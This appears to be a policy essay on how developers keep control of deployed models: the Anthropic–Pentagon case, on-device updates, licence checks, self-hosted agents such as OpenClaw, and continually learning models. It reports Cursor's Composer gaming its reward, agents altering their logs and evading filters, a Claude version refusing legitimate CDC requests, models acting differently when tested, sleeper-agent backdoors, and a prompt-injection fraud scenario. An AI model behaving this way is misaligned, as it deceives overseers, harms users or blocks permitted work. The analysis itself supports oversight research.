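The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic supplies models to the Pentagon. Anthropic hands a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and cloud companies and the Pentagon test it before anyone uses it in operations. After that, the model can't be changed, only replaced completely with a new version. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores.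 The two disputed restrictions are contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

This account rests on evidence that Anthropic submitted. The government had the models on its own systems and had strong reason to dispute the account, but it changed its argument instead. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

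That revised fear is reasonable in general. The sleeper agent experiments showed that a model can behave well in tests and still respond to a hidden trigger, so the Pentagon's testing can't rule out sabotage. Training can also cause problems for a customer without any sabotage. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its partners to fix this. But every supplier of a large model could hide something in it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model, and Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms without objecting.

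The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism. In April the appeals court in Washington had refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed a limited financial loss for one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

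National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ. The law before the California court concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The law before the Washington court covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. The majority counted as manipulation Anthropic's training of Claude not to perform certain tasks. On this reading, a developer can be a supply chain risk even if it has no access to a model after delivery. That could discourage developers from building safeguards into models they sell to the US government.

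Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

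### What the Pentagon's protection costs

Anthropic's best answer to the Pentagon was that it could not access or change a deployed model, but this also means that it could not correct one. Suppose Anthropic discovers on its own servers that a version of Claude ignores instructions to stop, and the Pentagon runs a model with the same fault. Anthropic can warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but it can't check whether the fault has already caused harm, add a classifier, restore an older version or switch the model off. The Pentagon's tests, which protect it from bad replacements, also delay the fix.

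The customer can still shut the model off, and some agencies acted quickly in February. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration said it would immediately suspend Anthropic's models on a platform it runs for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Pentagon, however, gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In June, Anthropic took less than five hours to withdraw Fable 5 from the public. The 180 days were a deadline for an orderly replacement, and the Pentagon could presumably stop a dangerous model much sooner. But it allowed itself that long to remove a product that it called an "unacceptable national security threat" in its own memo, which suggests how hard it is to give up a model that people rely on.

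A military has good reasons to accept this drawback, because a remote switch would let a company's managers, or anyone who broke into its systems, interrupt an operation. The foreign hospital that fears an American export order is in a similar position. Keeping the developer out makes the service more dependable for both, but leaves them responsible for noticing and fixing faults.

### Phones, cars and robots

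Device makers usually keep more control over the models they install than Anthropic has over Claude Gov. Apple's on-device language model, as described by the company in 2025, has about 3 billion weights, and new versions arrive with operating system updates. On many Android phones, Google's Gemini Nano runs inside a system service called AICore, which can download a new model without a full system update. Google says AICore keeps no record of requests or answers after processing them. This protects the owner's privacy, but it also prevents anyone from searching old conversations for a fault, as the host of a central model can.

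These models are much weaker than the best hosted ones. Apple said its model was not designed to be a chatbot for general knowledge, and phones send many harder requests to servers. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. A phone has far less memory than such a card, so the models it can run probably lag further behind. A phone's model is therefore less useful for designing a weapon, but it can still mislead many people.

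In December 2024, Apple's notification summaries falsely reported to some iPhone owners, citing the BBC, that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. The BBC made its complaint public on 13 December. Apple switched off summaries for news apps 45 days later, in an update on 27 January 2025. Part of the delay came from Apple's slowness to decide, but even after the update was released, phones without it could still produce false headlines.

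Installing an update doesn't guarantee a repair. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the US to strengthen the checks on driver attention in Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and sent out the fix wirelessly. The US road safety regulator opened an inquiry in April 2024 into whether the fix was adequate, after crashes involving cars that already had it. The regulator noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

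In June 2025, Google announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model for robots that must work without a network. It turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. Google described its larger robotics model, which also uses remote servers, as more powerful. Google advises connecting the on-device model to separate low-level controllers that handle critical safety functions. A person nearby can also press an emergency stop, which may be faster than any remote command but halts only one robot.

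Developers can adapt the robot model to a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations. This makes later corrections harder, because a fix to the original model may not work with the adapted version. App developers can also specialise Apple's shared model for one task by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. Each adapter works with only one version of the model, so developers must train a new one when Apple changes the model.

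### How long a fix takes to spread

Suppose a fix is ready, and every 14 days half of the devices that still lack it install it. After t days, the share still running the faulty version is:

0.5^(t/14)

After 30 days, 23% of devices still have the fault, and after 60 days 5% do. The average device keeps it for about 20 days after the fix is released (14 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). In the earlier formula for harm, that adds about 20 units on top of the time the developer needed to notice the problem and prepare the fix. A host that changes all its servers at once adds almost none. If 5% of the devices never update and stay in use for a year, the added harm rises from about 20 units to about 37.

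Real updates can be much slower. Apple reported that 68% of iPhones were running iOS 18 on 21 January 2025, 127 days after its release. At the assumed pace, the share would have been 99.8%. If a constant fraction of the remaining phones had updated each day, the number left to update would have halved about every 77 days.

| Time for half the remaining devices to update | Still faulty after 30 days | Still faulty after 90 days | Average delay per device |
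|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Almost none | Almost none | 1.4 days |
| 14 days | 23% | 1% | 20 days |
| 77 days, as for iOS 18 | 76% | 44% | 111 days |

The iOS figures probably overstate the delay for an urgent repair. Many owners put off a major new version because they don't want its changes, and Apple also issues security fixes for older versions. Phones that can run Apple's language model are also newer than average. Among iPhones introduced in the previous four years, 76% had iOS 18 by the same date, which implies a halving time of about 62 days. A manufacturer should measure how quickly its small urgent updates spread, and count the devices that never install them, to estimate how fast it could correct a faulty model.

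### Ways to keep control of distributed copies

Compulsory updates are the most direct way to shorten the delay. They need little personal data, since a device only has to report which version it runs. The larger risk is that a faulty update will break many devices at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty file and withdrew it after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Withdrawing the file did not fix them, and staff had to repair many by hand. A developer can limit this danger by updating a few devices first, but the others then keep the old fault for longer.

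Attackers can also use an update system to break into customers' computers. In 2020 Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. The Pentagon's fear of a malicious update therefore has a precedent, although SolarWinds was itself a victim of that attack.

A copy of a model with an expiring licence stops working unless the developer renews the licence. If each copy renews every 30 days on its own schedule and the developer ends all renewals, half the copies stop within 15 days and the rest within 30. No faulty copies remain in use after a month, compared with 23% in the update example. The developer could also renew only copies that have installed a fix.

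The licence period is also the longest time a device can go without contact. A one-day licence would stop a dangerous model quickly, but a model on a ship would stop working on its second day out of range, and a day-long fault in the renewal service could stop every customer's copy. The developer also learns from each renewal that a copy is in use, and may learn roughly where. Business software already uses similar checks. Under one of Microsoft's schemes for large organisations, Windows computers must contact a licensing server at least every 180 days. A safety licence would have to be stricter, because under this scheme the customer runs the server, and a computer that misses the deadline shows warnings but keeps working.

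A customer who can alter the software can remove a licence check, so a stronger design also encrypts the weights and uses confidential computing to hide the model from the customer. Each time the server starts, the developer checks the processor's signed statement and sends a key that unlocks the weights. The developer can refuse to send the key at the next start, but a server that stays on will keep running the model unless the program also checks whether the licence has expired.

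Nvidia sells data-centre processors with this kind of protection, and Google said in 2025 that it would use them to run Gemini in customers' data centres. The statement need not reveal any prompts, so customers may give up little privacy. But the model won't start if the key service is down, and the protection is not secure against the owner of the machine. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD versions of this technology with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the server, which a customer with its own data centre always has. Encryption would therefore stop an ordinary business from copying the weights, but probably not a determined government.

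The Pentagon would reject any design that let Anthropic withhold a key during a war. Instead, the Pentagon could hold the keys itself and agree in its contract to receive fault reports, name an officer who can stop the model, and practise stopping it. It could then respond quickly to a fault that Anthropic found elsewhere, without Anthropic being able to shut the model down remotely. This works only if the customer wants to stop the model. If the customer is misusing it, or would rather keep a faulty model than lose the service, Anthropic can refuse to supply the next version but can do nothing about the version already installed.

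## Agents that users run themselves

The Pentagon can deny Anthropic access to Claude Gov because the weights are on its own systems. Users of agents can gain some of the same independence even when the model stays on the developer's servers. An agent needs a model to choose each step, but the rest of the agent can run on the user's own computer. Such an agent is self-hosted, whether its model is hosted or local.

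| Part | What it does | Where it usually is | What the model's host can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step | The host's servers, or the user's machine | Screen requests, change the model or refuse service, if it hosts the model |
| Control loop | Sends tasks to the model, carries out its answers and starts scheduled jobs | The user's machine | Nothing directly |
| Memory | Keeps old conversations, notes and standing instructions | The user's machine | Read whatever the agent includes in a request |
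| Tools | Run commands, browse the web, send messages | The user's machine and outside services | See the results that the agent sends back |
| Credentials | Give access to the model, email, files or payments | The user's machine | Cancel only the key to its own model |

An agent that uses a hosted model must send the host a new request for every step, so the host still has considerable influence over it. But the host can't delete a note from the agent's memory, cancel a scheduled job or withdraw the agent's access to a mailbox. The user can also choose which model will take over if the host stops responding.

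### OpenClaw and its backup models

The best-known self-hosted agent is OpenClaw, free software that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. A program called the gateway connects it to apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes how the gateway combines each message with the chat history, saved skills and a list of permitted tools, then calls a model. The agent can run programs on the user's computer.

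OpenClaw had 247,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub by 2 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). Stars measure interest rather than use, but the article also estimates that more than 135,000 installations were running in early April. Penligent, a security company, traces that figure to a count of only the installations exposed to the internet, so the true total was probably higher.

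OpenClaw's *Model failover* explains what happens when a model stops responding. The software first tries any other accounts the user has with the same provider, then goes through the user's list of backup models. By default, scheduled jobs use this list too. But if the user has picked a particular model for a conversation, OpenClaw reports the failure instead of switching. These features help during an outage, and they also apply when a host revokes a key.

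### An account closed at noon

Suppose a plumber runs the agent OpenClaw on her home computer. Every hour it reads her email and sends invoices, using a hosted model with a local one as backup. One morning it reads an email containing hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection, and as a result saves a note in its memory to put a fraudster's bank details on every invoice. The company hosting the model notices the fraud and closes her account at noon.

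A script that the agent started at 11:58 keeps sending invoices because it no longer needs the model. At 1 p.m. the hourly job starts. The hosted model's server refuses the connection, so OpenClaw switches to the local model, which reads the same note and sends more false invoices from the same mailbox.

| Part | What happens after noon | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to the hosted model | They fail | The host has already done so |
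| Script started at 11:58 | It finishes | The plumber |
| Hourly job | It runs on the local model | The plumber, or a cloud company if she had rented the computer |
| False note in memory | It stays and misleads the next model | The plumber |
| Access to the mailbox | It lasts until it expires or someone revokes it | The plumber or the email company |
| Invoices already sent | They stay in customers' inboxes | Customers can refuse to pay, and banks may block the payments |

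The local model is probably weaker, but copying bank details onto an invoice isn't difficult. If the agent had been attacking a well-defended network, losing the hosted model might have hindered it more.

The host's coverage was 100%, but the harm continued because the agent changed models. For self-hosted agents, a better measure is the share of agents that stop when the host acts. If 1,000 agents have the same false note and 300 of them have a backup model, closing all their accounts would stop at most 700.

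With OpenClaw's standard settings, refusing a request can be more effective than closing an account. When a provider reports that it has refused a request under its safety rules, OpenClaw generally ends the attempt and does not try the user's backup models. The exception is that if OpenAI refuses a request on cybersecurity grounds, OpenClaw may retry it once on another OpenAI model, Daybreak Blue. A host could therefore refuse the plumber's invoice requests and warn her before it closes the account, and it would keep seeing what her agent tries to do. This works only while users keep the standard settings, and anyone can change OpenClaw's code.

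### Exposed installations and slow repairs

OpenClaw's gateway is supposed to accept connections only from the user's own machine, but many users have opened it to the internet, some by mistake. An outsider who gets into an exposed gateway may be able to command the agent and use its credentials.

The first two rows of the table draw on eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Penligent gives the third count, and *ASTELD* (2026) repeats the fourth from other reports.

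| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Exposed | Open to remote takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | More than 21,000 installations | No figure |
| Early February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses | 12,812 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | About 42,900 addresses | About 15,200 |
| Late March | Not named | More than 500,000 installations | More than 15,000 |

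These numbers do not form a reliable growth curve. Some scans count any gateway that responds, while others count control panels or installations with a known flaw. One address can also have several installations.

They still give a rough idea of how slowly repairs spread. OpenClaw released version 2026.1.29 in late January to fix a serious flaw, which became public on 3 February. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that a malicious web page could steal a token from the user's browser, connect to the gateway, turn off its safety controls and run commands. The attack worked even on gateways that accepted only local connections, because it went through the user's browser.

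On 9 February, about 35% of the exposed addresses still appeared open to takeover. By late March the share had fallen to about 3%, but the number of such addresses had barely changed. New users normally install the latest version, so the share can fall even if nobody repairs an old installation. The two counts may also include different flaws, so they can't show how many owners updated.

There is less evidence about how often attackers used these openings. The Toronto notice reported no confirmed widespread exploitation, but OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) says researchers had confirmed active exploitation in several countries. The OECD summary is AI-generated and does not give the number of victims. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but that does not prove attackers got in through OpenClaw.

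Cloud companies could speed up repairs, because many "self-hosted" agents run on rented servers. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* examined about 2,500 vulnerable installations and found 74% of them at DigitalOcean, Alibaba and Tencent. These companies can warn their customers and could suspend a server that keeps causing harm, but they have no such control over a computer in someone's home.

Updates to OpenClaw will not remove every danger. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) analysed 180 security problems reported on GitHub and found 59 types of weakness, many involving access control, leaked data or unsafe execution of commands. The study concludes that the software repeatedly trusts things it should not, so these are not isolated bugs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points to a more basic problem, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent that can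 read private data, take in outside text and send messages out may follow instructions hidden in that text and leak the data. OpenClaw has all three abilities, and much of its usefulness depends on them.

A model's host can reduce this problem by training the model to resist hidden instructions. That helps agents that use the hosted model, even if their owners never update OpenClaw.

### Local models open to strangers

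People often run open-weight models with Ollama, a free program that can let other computers use the model. If the owner leaves it open to the internet, strangers can send requests at the owner's expense, and no developer screens those requests.

The security firms SentinelOne and Censys observed 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse* reports that 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread* reports that 48% of the servers could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. An attacker who finds one that can use tools may therefore be able to act through someone else's computer as well as generate text.

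The number of genuine servers is uncertain. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, using data from around September 2025, counted only about 10,600 after excluding machines that looked like decoys set up to attract attackers. The figure of 175,000 also includes servers that appeared only briefly during the 293 days. In May 2026 the security firm Cyera estimated that about 300,000 were exposed. These scans all miss local models behind a home or office firewall, so they can't show how many people run models outside a developer's control.

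Ollama's users also have to install patches themselves. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders use three requests to read a server's memory, including keys and other users' conversations. Ollama released the fix on 25 February, 69 days before Cyera published the details. Owners therefore had time to update before most attackers knew about the flaw, but little reason to hurry.

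### Cutting off the software in between

A host can also restrict the software that people use to reach its model. On 4 April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate Claude plans with OpenClaw. It cited limited capacity. The Next Web reports that one OpenClaw agent running all day could use computing worth $1,000 to $5,000 at API prices, while Anthropic's Max subscription cost $200 a month. Users could still connect OpenClaw to Claude if they paid for what they used.

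The restriction made it more expensive to run an agent on Claude, but users could easily switch models. Eight days before it took effect, Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw 🦀* (2026) explained how to move an agent to an open model, either through a hosting service or on a computer with 32 GB of memory. It suggested asking Claude Code or another agent to make the change. If Anthropic had imposed the restriction to stop a user from misusing an agent, switching models would have let the misuse continue, although it would have solved the problem if the reason had been a dangerous fault in Claude.

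OpenAI had a different reason for trying to cut off Cursor, a popular coding tool that offers models from several developers. It said it could not trust Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, to follow OpenAI's terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. It would not supply new models in the meantime.

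OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. It temporarily extended Cursor's access on 12 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build on 30 November, and two days later OpenAI announced a new agreement to keep its models in it. The agreement includes OpenAI's GPT-6 models and stronger protections on how their outputs can be used, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

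Even if OpenAI had cut off Cursor, many users would have noticed little. Cursor's chief executive said that OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) notes that developers could also have kept using those models in Cursor with their own API keys. Ending the contract with Cursor would therefore not have stopped individual users from using the models there.

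OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most its contract allowed, because it wanted developers to keep their access for as long as possible. The case therefore doesn't show how fast OpenAI could act in an emergency, but it does show that a dispute can affect an intermediary's customers even when they have no part in it. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out that Europe's cloud switching rules protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

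### What users gain

The owner of a self-hosted agent can keep working during such disputes. If a provider has an outage or a government orders it to withdraw a model, the agent can switch to another model and keep its memory and tools. The same feature let the plumber's agent continue the fraud. A software company can't easily build a fallback that works during a political shutdown but fails during a justified ban, because the agent may receive the same error message in both cases.

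Self-hosting can also protect privacy, but only a local model keeps the whole conversation on the user's machine. A careful user with a local model may get better privacy than any host offers. An agent with a hosted model still sends the host its recent history and any private files it needs for the task. Mistakes in setting up an agent can expose even more, and may give strangers the contents of a mailbox. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs, who found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that leaked complete configuration files, including keys.

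The owner can also inspect the agent's records without asking a company. For the plumber, these might show when the false note appeared and which invoices went out afterwards. But an agent that can run any program on the computer may be able to alter its own logs, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A log is more trustworthy if the agent sends each entry to a separate machine, where it can add entries but not change them. Few home users are likely to set this up without help.

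### Identifiers and duties on other companies

Other companies could stop an agent when the host of its model cannot. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, which would show people and services that they are dealing with an agent and could link it to whoever is responsible for it. If the plumber's agent attached an identifier to each invoice, a customer could report the agent to the email company, which could block it without closing the plumber's mailbox.

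The identifier would belong to the agent, not to its account with a host, so it would keep working when the agent changed models. But a criminal could remove it from open-source software or have the agent use a website as a person would. Services could refuse agents without identifiers, though they would first have to distinguish those agents from people. Identifiers are therefore more useful for dealing with faulty agents run by honest owners than for preventing deliberate misuse. A permanent identifier could also reduce privacy by letting companies track everything a person's agent does.

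Governments could also require the companies that provide an agent's tools, such as email companies and banks, to offer credentials that expire quickly, to limit how much an agent may send or spend, and to give owners one place to revoke its access. If the mailbox credential in the example had expired every hour, the fraud would have ended by about 1 p.m. unless the plumber renewed it. But she would also have had to renew it every hour on ordinary days. A daily expiry would be more practical but could allow nearly a day of false invoices.

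A longer-lasting credential that the email company can suspend quickly might work better. When the model's host closes the account, it could warn the email company, since it may have seen in the agent's requests which services the agent uses. The email company could then pause outgoing messages and ask the plumber to check them. A false warning would interrupt a legitimate business, so the host should include evidence and the owner should have a quick way to appeal.

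These duties would let more companies stop an agent, which makes it more likely that one will do so by mistake or for commercial reasons. A bank could block rivals' agents and call it a safety measure. The risk is smaller if each company can suspend only the access it provides. The plumber would then lose her mailbox connection for an afternoon but keep her files, her local model and the rest of her agent.

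## Whether models that learn from experience would stay centrally hosted

The plumber's agent changed its notes but not its model's weights. If it had also adjusted those weights as it worked, much of its ability would have come from what it learned after release. Only a host that controlled the machine holding the new weights could then fully correct the agent.

### The proposal for an era of experience

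Reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton made the best-known case for such systems in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI developers are running out of useful human data, and that a model that only imitates people can't discover what nobody knows yet. They want agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

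Such an agent would have one continuous stream of experience lasting months or years, instead of separate conversations. It would act through software, sensors and machines as well as text. Its rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's resting heart rate. Many chatbots instead learn from raters who judge an answer without seeing its consequences. The agent might also plan and reason in forms other than human language.

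A second network would choose which measurements count as success. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then change the mix if the user is unhappy with the results.

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that a system which stops thinking in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also expect some safety benefits:

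- **Adaptation.** The agent could work around broken hardware, or notice that its behaviour upsets people and change it.
- **Correctable goals.** People could adjust a bad reward step by step, before an agent told to make paperclips used up the Earth's resources.
- **A natural brake.** Experiments in the physical world take time, so an agent that designs drugs must still wait for the trials.

These benefits are real but limited. An agent that learns to work around broken hardware may also learn to work around a filter, much as OpenAI's agents kept finding routes to the internet in July 2026. Correcting a reward step by step works only if people dislike the fault, and many users liked GPT-4o's flattery. Waiting for real-world results hardly slows an agent that writes code, because it can see within seconds whether the code runs. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect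 alignment.

They don't discuss who would run these agents. A health agent that follows one person for years could keep what it learns on a company's servers or on the person's phone.

### How learning in use differs from retraining

A conventional model stops learning when its developer releases it. The blogger Goedecke points out that changing a live model's weights is mechanically simple, since the developer could keep feeding new conversations into its existing training process. Many developers instead collect records of use and train a later version on them. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom imagines Anthropic adding successful Claude Code sessions to a new model every month, and does not count this as continual learning. A host that retrains monthly keeps serving the model it tested until the next version is ready, whereas a model that learns in use soon differs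 from the tested version.

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model already knew. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that researchers first saw this more than 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models. A model could presumably forget its safety training in the same way. In tampering tests by Hossain and colleagues, harmless fine-tuning weakened safeguards, which suggests that this risk is real.

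Researchers disagree about how close a solution is. According to Transformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the problem to last for years, while Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Sutton, who co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. But in March 2026 Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik still described deployed AI as unable to learn from its mistakes without engineers, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*.

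*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) proposes using the same model as teacher and student. Both receive the task, but only the teacher also receives a worked example. The student attempts the task, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own attempts, the updated model stays close to its previous behaviour.

Many products avoid the problem by saving notes outside the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* considers whether notes might be enough without changing the weights, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model that can read a million tokens at once and needs half that space for its current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then, the developer may have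 released a better model.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, doubts that notes can replace learning, arguing in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that real understanding has to be in the weights. He asks readers to imagine a model trained only on text from before linear algebra was invented. Such a model seems unlikely to be able to build up the whole subject by leaving itself notes.

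If models can learn enough from experience by keeping written notes, hosts will find it easier to monitor and correct what they learn, because hosts can search the text and delete a false entry. Nobody can yet reliably find and remove a single error in a model's weights, where one update may slightly change millions of numbers.

The table shows what systems described in 2025 and 2026 change, and how often.

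| System | What changes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with memory files | Text outside the weights | After any task |
| Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting a programmer's next edit | One set of weights for all users | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Composer, Cursor's coding agent | One set of weights for all users | As often as every 5 hours |
| Datawizz's service for businesses | A customer's specialised model | As often as the customer chooses |

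The figures for Tab and Composer come from Cursor. Datawizz (2026) sells the service it describes and lists drift and overfitting to recent traffic among the known problems of continuous learning. Another vendor, Baseten (2026), calls continual learning for a single fixed task "essentially solved", since a company can retrain when its data changes. The claim is plausible for sorting invoices, but it gives little reason to expect the same of an agent that has to learn new kinds of work.

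### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor has given the most detailed account of a model that learns from live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that Cursor doesn't rely only on simulated coding tasks because a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well, but the programmer's behavior is much harder to simulate.

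In each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. Cursor collects billions of tokens, converts the responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new checkpoint and releases it if it finds no significant regressions. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

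Composer also learned to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

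A host that patches a system like this has to correct the reward as well as the model. If Cursor had restored an older checkpoint but kept discarding invalid requests, Composer would probably have learned the same behavior again.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide, since users who need working code will complain. This is convincing for faults that users notice and dislike, but less so for a hidden security hole, which may cause no complaint until someone exploits it. Testing before release can miss faults too. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says a model can sometimes tell when it is in a simulated environment and behave differently there.

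The short cycle also makes slow-acting faults harder to trace. At one checkpoint every five hours, Cursor could release 144 versions in 30 days, so no version would stay in use for long.

Each Composer checkpoint is frozen while people use it, so the model is retrained very frequently rather than learning during use. Composer still shows that a host can keep a rapidly changing model under central control, with one current version to test and replace.

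### Three ways to arrange the learning

A developer could pool all its customers' experience in one model, as Cursor does. The developer could instead keep a shared model fixed and give each customer an adapter or a memory, or let each customer run a separate model that learns on site or on a device.

| Task | One shared learner on the host's servers | Shared model with an adapter or memory per customer | Separate learners on site or on devices |
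|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The host can compare all users of the same version | The host can see all use, but a fault may affect only one customer | The developer sees only what owners share |
| Testing | One new version per update | Every adapter together with the shared model | Each owner, if anyone |
| Patching | One change reaches everyone, but later learning may undo it | A change to the shared model reaches everyone, but adapters may not fit it | Each owner installs the patch, which may conflict with what the learner has learned |
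| Rollback | Everyone loses recent learning | One customer can go back alone | The owner needs to have saved an earlier state |
| Withdrawal | The host can stop it for everyone | The host can stop one adapter or the whole service | Only the owner can stop it, unless the developer built in a licence check |

A single model that learns from all its users is the easiest to monitor and replace, but its mistakes reach everyone. A group of users could also deliberately give it misleading feedback. If 10,000 accounts rewarded insecure code, the next checkpoint might write more of it for all customers.

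Separate adapters keep that damage from spreading. With the usual kind, the customer's version of the model replaces W, a table of the shared model's weights, with W + BA, where B and A are two smaller tables. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, then B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The host can keep one copy of the large model in memory and apply the right adapter to each customer's requests.

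Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A custom version might suit a bank with unusual code, but the host would find it harder to detect a fault confined to that version, because it couldn't look for the same complaint from thousands of other customers.

Federated learning combines central control with learning on devices. Google has used it since 2017 to improve word suggestions in its phone keyboard. A phone downloads the shared model, trains it briefly on what the owner types, and sends the resulting weight changes to Google's server. The server averages the changes from many phones to produce the next shared model. The text stays on the phone, but Google can still test the new model, hold it back or return to an earlier one.

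This protects privacy but makes monitoring harder. Google can't read the text behind a suspicious change, and if encryption hides each phone's contribution, it can't easily tell which phone sent a harmful one. The keyboard model is tiny compared with a modern coding agent, so it isn't evidence that phones could train one. Fully separate learners would give the developer even less control, since they need not send anything back.

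### Restoring a model that has kept learning

When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it discarded one update. Rolling a continuously learning model back a month also removes everything useful it has learned since then. If a hospital's scheduling agent has spent that month learning how a new clinic schedules patients, the restored agent will repeat its old mistakes.

The host could restore the old weights and retrain them on the month's records, leaving out the data that caused the fault. But it would need to have kept the records and to know which data that was. The records would also come from versions of the model that no longer exist. Jackson and colleagues try to train each model only on its own recent actions, because training on another version's actions is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

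There may also be no clean point to return to. If a fault appears suddenly, the host can test the middle of its 144 monthly checkpoints, see which half contains the change, and repeat. It would find the first faulty checkpoint in about eight tests. But a fault can also grow slowly. Suppose it starts in one conversation out of 10,000 and becomes 2% more common with each checkpoint. After n checkpoints the rate is:

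0.0001 × 1.02ⁿ

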